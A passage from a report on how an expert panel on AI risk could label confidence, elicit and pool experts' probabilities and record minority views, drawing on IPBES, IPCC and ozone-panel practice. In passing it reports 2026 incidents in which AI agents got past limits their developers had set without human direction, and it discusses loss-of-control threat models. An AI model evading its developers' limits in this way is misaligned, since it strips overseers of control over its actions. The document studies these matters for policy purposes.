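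IPBES started from an estimate of 8.1 million animal and plant species, including 5.5 million insect species. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the Red List of threatened species, had found that about 25% of species were threatened on average across the groups it had assessed. Data on insects were sparse and suggested a lower share, so IPBES used 10% for them.

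- Insects: 10% of 5.5 million is 550,000.
- All other species: 25% of 2.6 million is 650,000.

The total is 1.2 million, which IPBES rounded to one million because the inputs were so imprecise. (Purvis gives 625,000 for the non-insects, a small slip that disappears in the rounding.)

IPBES labelled the estimate "established but incomplete" in its detailed findings, but gave the number without a label in the summary's key messages. Whether the label fits depends on the input. The 25% was fairly solid, because it came from assessments of nearly 100,000 species and had stabilised as IUCN covered more groups. The insect share was weaker. Purvis's *How did IPBES Estimate '1 Million Species At Risk of Extinction'* gives a range of 10 to 15%, and at 15% the total would be nearly 1.5 million. IPBES called its 10% "tentative" but still labelled it "established but incomplete".

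The number of species on Earth was the weakest input. Published estimates run from 3 million to over 100 million, and Purvis regards 5 to 20 million as the reasonable range. If the same shares of species are threatened, a total of 5 million would mean about 740,000 threatened species, and 20 million would mean about 3 million. IPBES calls evidence "unresolved" when many studies reach different answers. The label IPBES gave the estimate of one million therefore suits the claim that a very large number of species is threatened, probably at least several hundred thousand. It suits the figure of one million less well, and readers could not have learned from it that the true number might be three times as high.

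Reason magazine's *U.N. Says 1 Million Species Will Go Extinct* objected that the estimate depended on the insects. Insects do supply almost half of it, but the other species would still come to 650,000. IPBES also had separate evidence, an estimate that people had reduced the integrity of land habitats by 30%. Ecologists have long found that the number of species an area can support rises with roughly the fourth root of its size, so a 30% reduction implies about 9% fewer species (1 − 0.7^0.25). Of 5.9 million land species, that is more than 500,000 without enough habitat to survive in the long run. This is a different quantity from the number threatened, but it supports the scale of the estimate.

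Adding a confidence term would not have made the wording clear. "Threatened" includes species listed as vulnerable on the Red List, which have at least a 10% chance of dying out within 100 years. At 10% per century, half of them would be gone in a little over 600 years. IPBES wrote in its key messages that the million species "already face extinction, many within decades", which most readers would take to mean that extinction is more certain and closer than that.

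### Neonicotinoids and bees

Farmers often coat seeds with neonicotinoids, insecticides that then spread into the plant's pollen and nectar. IPBES assessed their effects in its 2016 *Summary for Policymakers of the Assessment Report on Pollinators*, dividing the question into parts.

| Finding | Label |
|---|---|
| Neonicotinoids kill or harm bees under controlled conditions | Well established |
| They have some impact on the pollination bees provide | Established but incomplete |
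| They reduce the survival and reproduction of wild pollinators at actual field exposure | Established but incomplete |
| They affect managed honey bee colonies | Unresolved; the evidence conflicts |
| What counts as a realistic exposure in the field | Unresolved |

Separate labels are much more useful than a single label for "neonicotinoids harm bees" would have been. A government could see that the laboratory evidence was not in dispute, and that the disagreement about honey bees did not cancel the evidence about wild bees.

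Some of the labels are still doubtful. The finding on wild pollinators rested on what IPBES called "a recent study", in which Maj Rundlöf and colleagues compared Swedish oilseed rape fields sown with treated and untreated seed. "Established" implies agreement among studies, so it was a generous label for a finding that rested on one. Exposure in that study was also high, with nectar in the treated fields containing an average of 10.3 micrograms of the insecticide per kilogram, while the maximum levels in an earlier review averaged 1.9. A critic could reasonably ask whether the result would hold on a typical farm.

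IPBES also used its terms inconsistently within a single paragraph. It wrote that the few field studies of pesticides gave conflicting evidence and labelled this "established but incomplete", then wrote that the evidence on honey bee colonies was conflicting and labelled that "unresolved". The first label seems to apply to the description of the literature, and the second to the question the literature addressed. If an AI panel labelled descriptions of the literature, "experts disagree about loss of control" would be "well established". The panel can prevent this inconsistency by wording every labelled finding as a claim about the world.

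In 2017 Ben Woodcock and colleagues reported an experiment on honey bees at 33 sites in three countries. Exposed colonies did worse in Hungary, while in Germany there were some positive effects. The earlier studies may therefore have disagreed because their conditions differed, not because some were wrong. If a label had given this as a possible reason, governments would have known what kind of study to pay for.

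In this case, the word "unresolved" covered two problems. Researchers had conflicting results on honey bees, and they disagreed about what dose makes a fair test. More field trials help with the first problem, but they help with the second only if both sides accept the dose in advance.

### How the ozone panel conveys confidence

The Scientific Assessment Panel has no fixed scale like IPBES's. It uses ordinary words, numbers with ranges, and comparisons with its earlier reports. For the cause of the Antarctic hole, the 1988 report used "strongly indicates", and the 1989 assessment added a range. In the 2022 assessment, the panel wrote that the total amount of ozone overhead "is expected to return" to its 1980 level, as Common Dreams quotes it, and gave about 2066 as the date for the Antarctic. It described the evidence of recovery so far outside the Antarctic as limited and its confidence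 as low, using the IPCC's words without giving readers a table that defined them.

Readers usually learn more from a numerical range than from a confidence term. Stephen Montzka and colleagues put the unexpected rise in CFC-11 emissions at 13,000 tonnes a year, plus or minus 5,000. A delegate can see that the rise was almost certainly real but that its size was rather uncertain. The term "established but incomplete" would not have separated these two judgements. An assessment loses this kind of information when it gives the one-million estimate as a single figure with a confidence term.

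Without fixed terms, the authors can also say exactly what they are unsure about. The panel could write that some of the extra CFC-11 came from a known region and that gaps in monitoring hid the source of the rest, which a vocabulary of four terms can't express.

Without a fixed scale, readers cannot compare findings. They cannot tell whether "strongly indicates" is stronger than "is expected to", or whether two chapters mean the same thing by "low confidence". Changes from one report to the next are also hard to follow. Paul Newman, a co-chair of the panel, told reporters that the signs of healing had been slight and preliminary four years earlier and that the numbers "have solidified a lot", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Says Ozone Layer Slowly Healing, Hole to Mend by 2066*. With a fixed scale, a government could have seen this change in the report as a different confidence term.

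Plain words probably work in the ozone assessments because most findings are about measurable quantities and the parties' delegates have read these reports for decades. NOAA's schedule for the 2026 assessment also set aside a five-day meeting in Geneva to review the Executive Summary. AI panels have fewer measurements to rely on and their readers are newer to the subject, so the panels have a greater need for fixed terms. They should also print a range wherever they have one.

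### How readers and authors use the terms

Readers interpret probability words as less extreme than authors intend. In 2009 David Budescu and colleagues gave 223 people at an American university sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probability each one conveyed. The answers differed substantially from the IPCC's definitions, even among people who could see the definitions. In 2014 Budescu and colleagues reported a much larger version of the study, in 24 countries and 17 languages, and again found that people read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC meant. People's answers were closer to the IPCC's definitions when the sentence included the numbers next to the words.

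For AI risk, misreading low probabilities matters most. If a panel calls an outcome "very unlikely", meaning under 10%, many readers will imagine a considerably higher probability. The panel can easily fix this by writing "very unlikely (under 10%)" every time, rather than giving the number once in an appendix. These experiments tested likelihood terms with members of the public, so they do not show how well officials understand "unresolved" or "established but incomplete".

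Authors have trouble with the terms too. Janzwood notes that the IPCC had not updated its framework since 2010, despite criticism that authors applied it inconsistently in the 2013–2014 report. A 2022 survey of IPCC authors by Astrid Kause and colleagues found that physical scientists knew the guidance better than authors from other disciplines and followed it more often. Authors' confidence also rose more with the evidence than with agreement, although under the guidance it should depend on both. AI panels could have a similar gap between disciplines, because their members include lawyers, economists and a journalist as well as computer scientists. In *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, Miersch, Lamb and colleagues are still working out how to apply the guidance to policy research. Much of what an AI panel assesses is closer to policy research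 than to temperature measurements.

The InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC in 2010 and found that some authors had attached high confidence to statements too vague to refute. Any panel would rate the statement "AI may pose serious risks to society" as "well established", because almost nothing could count against it.

### Counting agreement as evidence

Some philosophers object to the agreement axis. They argue that if experts agree because of the evidence, scoring both agreement and evidence counts the evidence twice.

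Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and a study gets a result that is four times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds become four to one, or 80%. If five experts read and accept this study, the probability is still 80%. A panel that wrongly treated their opinions as five independent studies would multiply the odds by four each time, reach 1,024 to one, and report near certainty.

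In 2017, William Rehg and Kent Staley examined how IPCC authors had used "agreement" in practice. From a limited sample, they concluded that the authors were mostly recording how far separate research findings converged on a claim, and much less how many experts believed it. Such convergence is evidence for the claim. If satellites, balloons and ground stations all show the same loss of ozone, an error in one instrument cannot explain it. The objection is therefore strongest where the authors have few independent findings and instead count the experts who agree.

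The IPBES definition of agreement lets authors treat agreement in data, in publications and among experts as the same thing, but in AI these differ. In Field's survey, most experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but few had heard of instrumental convergence, so most cannot have considered the main argument for loss of control under its usual name. The agreement a panel finds also depends on whom it asks, since researchers who study misalignment do so partly because they take it seriously.

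The report should still include agreement among experts. When experts have checked a study independently, their agreement is some evidence that it is sound, and a government wants to know whether the next adviser will tell it the opposite. An AI panel can serve both purposes by using the agreement axis only for how far findings converge, and reporting separately what experts believe and how the panel found out.

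### Labels for five claims about AI

The table applies the IPBES definitions to five claims from the current debate. The last column lists what a government would need to know but could not learn from the IPBES term.

| Claim | IPBES term | Missing information |
|---|---|---|
| 1. In 2026, AI agents got past limits that their developers had set, with no human directing each step | Well established | None |
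| 2. In July 2026, the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low | Established but incomplete | The company and its reviewer give different reasons |
| 3. Access to an AI model makes people's plans for a biological attack much better | Unresolved | The studies tested models of different generations |
| 4. Newer models behaved better than Claude Mythos 5 in the UK institute's hacking exercise because of better training | Inconclusive | A disguised test could show much more within months |
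| 5. Humans are likely to lose control of AI agents, with catastrophic results, unless development stops or slows | Unresolved or inconclusive | The sides hold different threat models |

Claim 2 gets a reassuring term because Anthropic and METR both judged the risk to be low. The four-box model has no category for people who agree on a conclusion for different reasons.

Claim 3 resembles the honey bee case. In 2024 a RAND study found no statistically significant difference between attack plans that teams made with and without a chatbot. In 2025 Anthropic reported that people who used Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high on such plans as people who had only the internet. The results conflict, but the models were about two years apart, so both may be right. If the authors named the generation of model in the claim, much of the conflict might disappear. Neither study shows whether anyone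 could carry out the plans.

On claim 5, Yudkowsky and colleagues cite the same incidents as Kapoor and Narayanan but disagree with them about what those incidents imply for much more capable systems. There are no conflicting studies to weigh, and the panel cannot place the claim on the evidence axis without taking a side. Someone who accepts the escape model will call the claim "unresolved", because they see a well-supported argument and a year of incidents that confirm its early steps. Someone who wants evidence for each route to catastrophe will see almost none and call it "inconclusive".

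If the panel settles on "unresolved", claims 3 and 5 will carry the same term, and a minister would reasonably respond to both by funding more studies. That is the right response to claim 3, but for claim 5 it could fund years of incident reports without bringing the two sides closer, and the minister might postpone a decision while waiting for them.

### Adding the reason to the label

Moss and Schneider's 2000 scheme used the label "competing explanations" for findings with much evidence but low agreement. IPBES's label, "unresolved", covers more cases but gives readers less information about them. Restoring the older label would help describe the disagreement over the cause of the 2026 incidents, but not disputes about how much proof is enough.

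IPBES already has part of a better solution. Its guide lists four sources of low confidence: imprecise words, unpredictable systems, limits of methods and data, and differences in how people understand the world. It also notes whether each can be reduced. Authors are supposed to name the main source in the chapter's traceable account, where few ministers will see it. An AI panel could print that source next to the confidence term.

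The list needs some changes for AI. "Differences in understanding of the world" combines rival causal models with rival values, but evidence may narrow disagreements about causes and rarely narrows those about values. The panel could choose from five reasons: studies conflict, explanations differ, standards of evidence differ, forecasts differ, or meanings differ. It should then state whether any observation could change the position. Disputes about values need no confidence term because they are not about the quality of the evidence.

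The authors also have to split a compound claim before labelling it. Claim 5 contains the sub-claims that divide Yudkowsky and colleagues from Kapoor and Narayanan. With labels and reasons, they might read as follows:

- In 2026, AI agents got past their limits with no human directing each step (*well established*).
- The main cause was the way companies train models, and better security would not have been enough (*unresolved: explanations differ; incidents at developers with good security would help to decide*).
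- Agents will outgrow the methods for controlling them (*inconclusive: forecasts differ; each new generation of models will give some evidence*).
- An agent outside human control could bring about a catastrophe (*inconclusive: standards of evidence differ; no test short of the event that both sides accept*).

The remaining part, that developers should stop or slow down, gets no label because it depends partly on values and an assessment does not prescribe policy. The panel also should not label the compound claim more favourably than its weakest part. The compound claim can be less likely than any of its parts. If four independent sub-claims each had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only 41%.

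This version is longer. The panel can limit the added length by giving reasons only where agreement is low or where people agree for different reasons, as with claim 2.

Experts may also disagree about the reason. An advocate of the escape model might say that explanations differ, while a critic says there is no evidence to explain. The panel should then print both answers, because the critic is in effect disputing the standard of evidence.

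Two inexpensive trials would show whether the repair works. Before publication, two groups of authors could label the same twenty findings without consulting each other. If they often chose different terms or reasons, the definitions would need more work. The panel could also show some officials a finding with only the term and others the same finding with the reason added, then ask what they would do next. If the officials who saw the reason still asked for more incident reports on the fourth sub-claim, the wording would have failed.

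## Reporting numerical estimates when experts are far apart

A minister who reads that a finding is "inconclusive" will probably still ask how likely the harm is, and experts have given widely different estimates. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who put the chance of extinction at about 50% without naming a period. It also cites Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly put it at 70% within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists LeCun's estimate as below 0.01%.

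A panel cannot average these figures because the four men were answering different questions. It has to collect comparable numbers itself or use numbers from someone who asked many experts the same question under the same conditions.

### How to elicit probabilities

Structured expert elicitation is a set procedure for turning experts' judgements into probabilities, and its organisers first decide whose views the numbers should represent. In 2023 AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. When the audience at a public event at Harvard later answered nearly the same question, the median was between 40 and 60%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The two groups answered more than two years apart and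 on different forms, but much of the gap probably comes from who chose to attend the event.

Next, the organisers define the event so that an outsider can tell whether it has happened. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed in June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute could rule that the suspension did not count, because the question covered only initial releases and Anthropic had already released both models.

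The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) used a looser definition, and respondents interpreted it differently. It asked people at a summit for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". One respondent did not count a future in which human preferences still had a major influence. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. A third was thinking largely of nuclear war, which the question allowed because it did not mention AI. Even one person's estimate can depend heavily on the event. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave 22% for an AI takeover and 46% for humanity having irreversibly damaged its future within ten years of building powerful AI.

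Each expert then answers alone and in writing, with reasons. For rare events, the answer format can greatly change the estimates. *A major flaw* (2025), a critique of LEAP, cites an earlier Forecasting Research Institute survey that asked about extinction in two ways. The median was 5% when people answered in percentages and one in 15 million when they answered in odds. Organisers should therefore try both formats before relying on either.

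In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers after the first round, and may then revise their own. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used it with 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Seeing other answers clears up misunderstandings, and anonymity makes it harder for famous members to dominate. Experts may still move towards the majority view, so a panel should publish the first-round answers beside the final ones.

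The last step is to score the experts on questions with known answers. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the standard method, which engineers and volcanologists have used since the 1990s. Experts answer "seed" questions from their own field, to which the organisers know the answers or soon will. For each question, an expert gives a low value that she thinks has a 5% chance of being too high, a middle value, and a high value that she thinks has a 5% chance of being too low. If she is well calibrated, then over 20 seed questions about one true answer should fall below her low value, nine between her low and middle values, nine between her middle and high values, and one above her high value.

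Her calibration score is the probability of seeing a mismatch at least as large as hers if her stated ranges were right. Her information score rises as her ranges get narrower. Cooke multiplies the two:

weight = calibration × information, or zero if calibration is below a cut-off

An expert who gives very wide ranges to avoid being wrong gains little. The organisers scale the experts' weights to add up to 1, then use them to combine the answers to the questions of interest.

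For AI, a panel could write seed questions about benchmark scores, investment or reported incidents. The answers would show which experts understand the field's progress, but not which are right about whether a misaligned system could cause a catastrophe.

### Two pooling formulas

Pooling means combining several experts' probabilities into one number by a stated formula. The simplest formula is the weighted average:

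P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Here p₁ is the first expert's probability and w₁ her weight. The other common formula is the geometric mean of odds. It turns each probability into odds, o = p/(1 − p), multiplies them together with the weights as exponents, and turns the result back into a probability:

O = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × …, and P = O/(1 + O)

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study of disagreement, the concerned group's estimate was 20% and the sceptical group's was 0.12%. With equal weights, the arithmetic mean is (20 + 0.12)/2, or about 10%. The geometric mean of the odds uses 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for the concerned group and 0.0012/0.9988, or about 0.0012, for the sceptical group. The product of these odds is about 0.0003, and its square root is about 0.0173, which converts to a probability of about 1.7%.

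Neither result represents the view of anyone in the study. The average is half the concerned group's figure and 84 times the sceptics'. The geometric result is a twelfth of the concerned group's figure and 14 times the sceptics'.

A minister who believes that one of the two groups has the right probability, but has no idea which, should use the average. However, the average barely depends on how sceptical the sceptics are. If they lowered their figure a hundredfold, to 0.0012%, the average would stay at 10%, while the geometric result would fall to 0.17%. The geometric formula also has the advantage that, if everyone interprets new evidence the same way, the result is the same whether the experts update before or after pooling. But a single expert who answers zero makes the geometric result zero. A commenter on the survey of AI safety leaders counted seven people who did so in the institute's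 2022 tournament.

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates argues that "means are misleading" when estimates span several orders of magnitude, and puts the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%. In the discussion, he accepts that there is also a reasonable case for simple averages.

The choice between reporting the average and the geometric mean of the experts' estimates can decide policy. Suppose a safeguard would certainly prevent the catastrophe and costs a twentieth of the damage the catastrophe would cause. On a plain comparison of expected costs, the safeguard is worth buying if the risk is above 5%. The average is above that threshold but the geometric mean is below it, so the minister's decision would depend on which one the panel's statistician chose.

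### A median, a histogram or two groups

A median is often a good summary because a few extreme answers barely affect it, but it fails when the answers form two clusters. Suppose that all eleven people in each of the institute's groups gave their group's figure. The median of the 22 answers would be midway between the two figures, at about 10%. Adding one concerned expert would raise it to 20%, and adding one sceptic instead would lower it to 0.12%, so a minister shown only the median would see a figure that depended largely on who was invited.

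A histogram would show that nobody holds the pooled view. It needs a logarithmic axis, with equal steps from 0.01% to 0.1%, 1% and 10%, because bars ten percentage points wide would group someone at 9% with someone at 0.12%. The chart would still not show who is in each cluster or why they differ.

A report on two groups can do that in a few sentences:

Eleven specialists chosen for their concern about AI gave a median estimate of 20% for the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100. Eleven participants chosen for their scepticism, mostly forecasters with good records on other subjects, gave a median of 0.12%. Eight weeks of discussion did not bring the two groups much closer. The organisers set the size of the groups, so it is not evidence of how common either view is.

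With both numbers, the minister can check whether her decision depends on the dispute. If the safeguard costs a thousandth of the damage, it is justified even at the lower estimate of 0.12%. If it costs a hundredth, only the concerned group's estimate justifies it, and she has to decide whose reasoning she finds better. A panel can also ask experts about such thresholds directly. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the Institute for Security and Technology's summary of a September 2026 survey of national security professionals, reports that 61% put the probability of catastrophe at or above their own threshold.

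Experts can also split into two clusters on questions other than extinction. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future*, 46% of respondents expect only a few actors to be able to develop frontier AI in 2035, and 54% expect dozens. Few chose anything in between, so an average would describe an outcome that hardly any of them expect.

Individual experts are also unsure of their own answers. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in LEAP forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. A chart of best guesses omits this individual uncertainty, so a panel should print experts' typical uncertainty ranges next to it.

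### The numbers on AI risk

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) summarises LEAP's ninth wave, the source of the newest figures. The table lists them alongside the other recent surveys and includes the 2023 researcher survey and the 2022 tournament for historical context.

| Source and date of answers | Who answered | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | LEAP experts | AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity within five years | Medians if AI progress is slow: 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050, 2% by 2100. If rapid: 1%, 5%, 10% |
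| Same | LEAP experts, superforecasters, public | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050 | Medians: 62%, 70%, 35% |
| *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, February 2026 | 59 people at a summit on existential risk | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | Median 25%, mean 34%; middle half 14–50%; range 5–95% |
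| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | Members of a 272-expert panel, on risks in their own field | Dangerous AI capabilities cause over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm by 2030 | Mean 21.5%; 12% with pragmatic mitigations |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 1,321 published AI researchers | Future AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment; no date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
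| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | AI specialists and superforecasters in the tournament | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Medians 3% and 0.38% |

Much of the spread comes from how each survey defines the event. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave a 21.5% chance of a catastrophe by 2030, while LEAP's gave 1% or less. But LEAP's threshold was about 800 million deaths, compared with a million for Saeri and colleagues, who would also count a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody. The type of average also matters, because a few high answers pull up the mean. In the 2023 survey, the mean was three times the median.

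Saeri and colleagues report a 95% interval of 16.9 to 26.4% around their main figure. The interval shows how precisely they estimated the panel's mean, but a hurried reader could mistake it for the range of expert opinion. The panel also put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. Readers cannot add these probabilities together, because one disaster could count under several risks.

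Producing a single LEAP figure raises a similar problem, because it requires the probability of rapid progress. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, but the panelists had forecast what share of LEAP members would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. Someone who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, and expects the panel to agree in 2030 on which description fits best, would give zero as her best guess of that share. The institute corrected the wording but maintained that its main findings stood, according to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

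Most of these samples lean toward one side of the debate. The summit's organisers acknowledge that their respondents had largely already concluded that the risks deserve attention, and a commenter objected that the reading list promoted some of the views the survey then measured. The 2023 survey drew on a much broader group and still found a wide spread of estimates. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of those respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

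In the 2022 tournament, AI specialists gave a median probability of 12% that AI would kill over 10% of humanity by 2100, and superforecasters gave about 2%. LEAP's experts gave 2 to 10% in 2026, depending on the pace of progress. Concern has apparently not risen, despite that year's incidents, but LEAP also includes economists and policy specialists, so the lower estimates may reflect who was surveyed rather than a change in opinion.

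### How forecasts of AI progress turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and that both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. Weighting forecasts by these scores would therefore do little to help choose between a 3% and a 0.38% chance of extinction.

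Superforecasters and specialists both underestimated AI progress, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters especially did so. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists had given 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

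This record is a reason to raise a low estimate of the probability of catastrophe if the forecaster expects slow progress, but it has no bearing on an estimate that is low because the forecaster thinks institutions would contain even very capable systems.

### Whether to publish such probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor make the main case against using these numbers in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate the risk of an asteroid impact from the laws of motion. Extinction by AI has no comparable past cases and no such theory, so estimates rely on personal judgement, and nobody has a track record on events of this kind. Narayanan and Kapoor call the result speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification". In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates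 are so uncertain*, titotal adds that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a tiny number, but it would apply to today's systems and not the future ones that people fear.

Waiting for a track record would not help much either. The concerned group's 20% estimate comes to about 0.3% a year if the risk is spread evenly over the years to 2100. Ten years without a catastrophe would lower the odds that this group is right rather than the sceptics by only about 3%.

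Some experts object to the questions themselves. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many of its questions were asked from the perspective of people who believe in existential risk, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If others declined for the same reason, the survey's risk estimates are too high.

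O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, argue that asking for predictions treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides the variety of their concerns. In mid-2024 they asked over 4,000 researchers what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use. This is compatible with the 2023 median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction, because a person can accept that estimate and still worry more about fraud. But a report that gave only the probability would misrepresent the field's priorities.

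The most familiar complaint about numerical estimates is false precision. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that Hubinger's 10% lends authority to a claim with no data behind it. Such numbers can also lose their definitions when they are repeated. Shendruk describes the 10% as the chance that AI will destroy humanity by 2030, but Hubinger had written "within the next decade", which runs to 2036.

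Defenders of numerical estimates reply that words hide larger differences than numbers do. In September 2026, Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). One reader may take that as 1% and another as 40%, and neither will notice that they disagree. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Hickman argues that probabilities also make people accountable, because others can check who forecasts well. A government without a numerical estimate will still act as if it had one, because doing nothing makes sense only if the risk is small or the remedy is useless.

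Both sides have a point, but the objections apply mostly to single pooled numbers for vaguely defined events. A number attributed to a named group and given with the exact question is presented as a record of what those people believe, not as a measurement of the risk. Saeri and colleagues say their own figures report beliefs.

The dispute is partly testable. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a one in four chance that, if it happens at all, it happens by 2031, which implies roughly 15% by 2031. A panel could fix several dozen questions about harms of that size in advance and check whether forecasters beat a simple extension of past trends. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes similar tournaments, which keep people accountable for short-term accuracy while asking them about the long term. If forecasters failed,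 or if their answers kept changing a thousandfold with the answer format, defenders of long-range estimates should give them up. If forecasters did well, critics should accept probabilities for harms of that size, though they could still reasonably reject those for extinction, which is much further from anything in the record.

### Scenarios without probabilities

A scenario describes what would follow if certain conditions held, but not how probable those conditions are. The ozone science panel uses scenarios when it calculates how much sooner the ozone layer would recover if all production of a substance stopped. It does not need to estimate the chance of a complete stop, because the delegates reading the report can bring one about. In its 2019 global assessment, IPBES compared several scenarios and found that nature continued to decline to 2050 in all except those with transformative change.

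In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published emissions scenarios and declined to say which were more likely. Stephen Schneider objected that policymakers would then guess the probabilities themselves. Two of the scenarios' developers, Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, replied that emissions depend on human choices, which do not have probabilities in the way natural events do. Schneider's fear partly came true when many researchers and journalists began treating a later high-emissions scenario, RCP8.5, as "business as usual", although it had become increasingly implausible.

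AI scenarios need more detail than most surveys give them. Saeri and colleagues describe their "pragmatic mitigations" in one sentence and concede that different experts may have imagined different policies. A panel should name the measures, say what would happen with and without them, and list early signs of each scenario. It can also show division without asking anyone for a probability, by counting how many experts hold each view. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) does this using interviews with 25 researchers.

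### When to use each form

A panel can decide whether to report probabilities by examining the question first and then the experts' answers. It should give scenarios without probabilities if an outsider could not tell whether the event had happened, if the outcome depends mainly on what the governments reading the report decide, or if the median changes more than tenfold when experts answer in odds instead of percentages. Gradual disempowerment meets the first condition, since experts do not agree on what would count as humans having lost influence. The tenfold limit is a matter of judgement, but the panel should set it before seeing any answers.

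If the question passes, the panel should plot the answers on a logarithmic axis. Where the answers form separate clusters, or where experts reach similar numbers through different threat models, it should report each group separately, with the group's median, range, size and recruitment method. It should leave out the pooled figure, because people will quote that instead of the group results. This applies, for example, to the probability of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity.

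Pooling estimates is appropriate when they form one cluster and the experts broadly share a causal model. The panel then reports the spread beside the pooled estimate. If it has scored the experts on enough similar questions, it can weight them by Cooke's method. Otherwise it should weight them equally. Cybercrime losses are a good candidate for pooling because the FBI publishes a figure every year, so anyone can later check the forecasts. LEAP's median expert expects reported losses in 2031 of $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid.

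## Recording minority views

A panel that reports each group's estimate separately still has to write findings in its own words, and some members may think those words are wrong. A minority view is a position that some members of an expert body hold but the body has not adopted in its main text. If members cannot put such a view in the report, they must either give way or delay everyone else's work. The ozone technology panel, TEAP, has long had a rule that lets members include minority views in its reports, though they have seldom used it.

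### What the rules require

TEAP and its committees write their reports by consensus, but under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel*, which the parties to the Montreal Protocol last revised in 2012, the reports "must reflect any minority views appropriately". The parties did not define "appropriately". They left operating procedures to the experts, and TEAP published procedures on consensus and strong opinions in 2013, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Primer*.

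Two other provisions protect members who disagree. TEAP must forward its committees' reports to the parties with any dissents intact. It may add comments, but the only changes it can make are editorial and factual corrections that the committee's co-chairs accept. The parties also decided that a strong opinion is not a conflict of interest, so firm views on a subject are not grounds for excluding a member from it.

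When the IPCC, the climate panel, cannot reach consensus, its rules require differing views on scientific, technical or socio-economic matters to go into the document concerned and differing views on policy to go into the record of the session, according to UNEP's *Background document on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2010). Readers of the report can therefore see a scientific dispute without searching the minutes. But the rule applies when government delegates meet to approve or accept a report, so it mainly helps governments that disagree. The IPCC separately tells authors to describe differing and possibly controversial views, especially those relevant to a policy debate.

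IPBES asks more of its authors. In decision 3/3, from January 2015, it told lead authors to identify differing views that have significant support and to give the arguments for them. They must also record any scientifically, technically or socio-economically valid view that they cannot reconcile with the consensus. If significant scientific differences remain after review, the review editors must ensure that an annex describes them. A later decision, 4/3, added a separate procedure for filling gaps in author teams. Both decisions are part of the current procedures, according to IPBES's *Procedures for the preparation of Platform deliverables*.

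Under the IPBES rules, authors describe a view that they may not share. This lets them include views from outside the author team, but it also lets the majority decide which views are valid and how strongly to put them. In TEAP's best-documented case, the dissenters wrote their own text. Their argument reached governments without being weakened, but only committee members had this option.

### Four votes on tomatoes and strawberries

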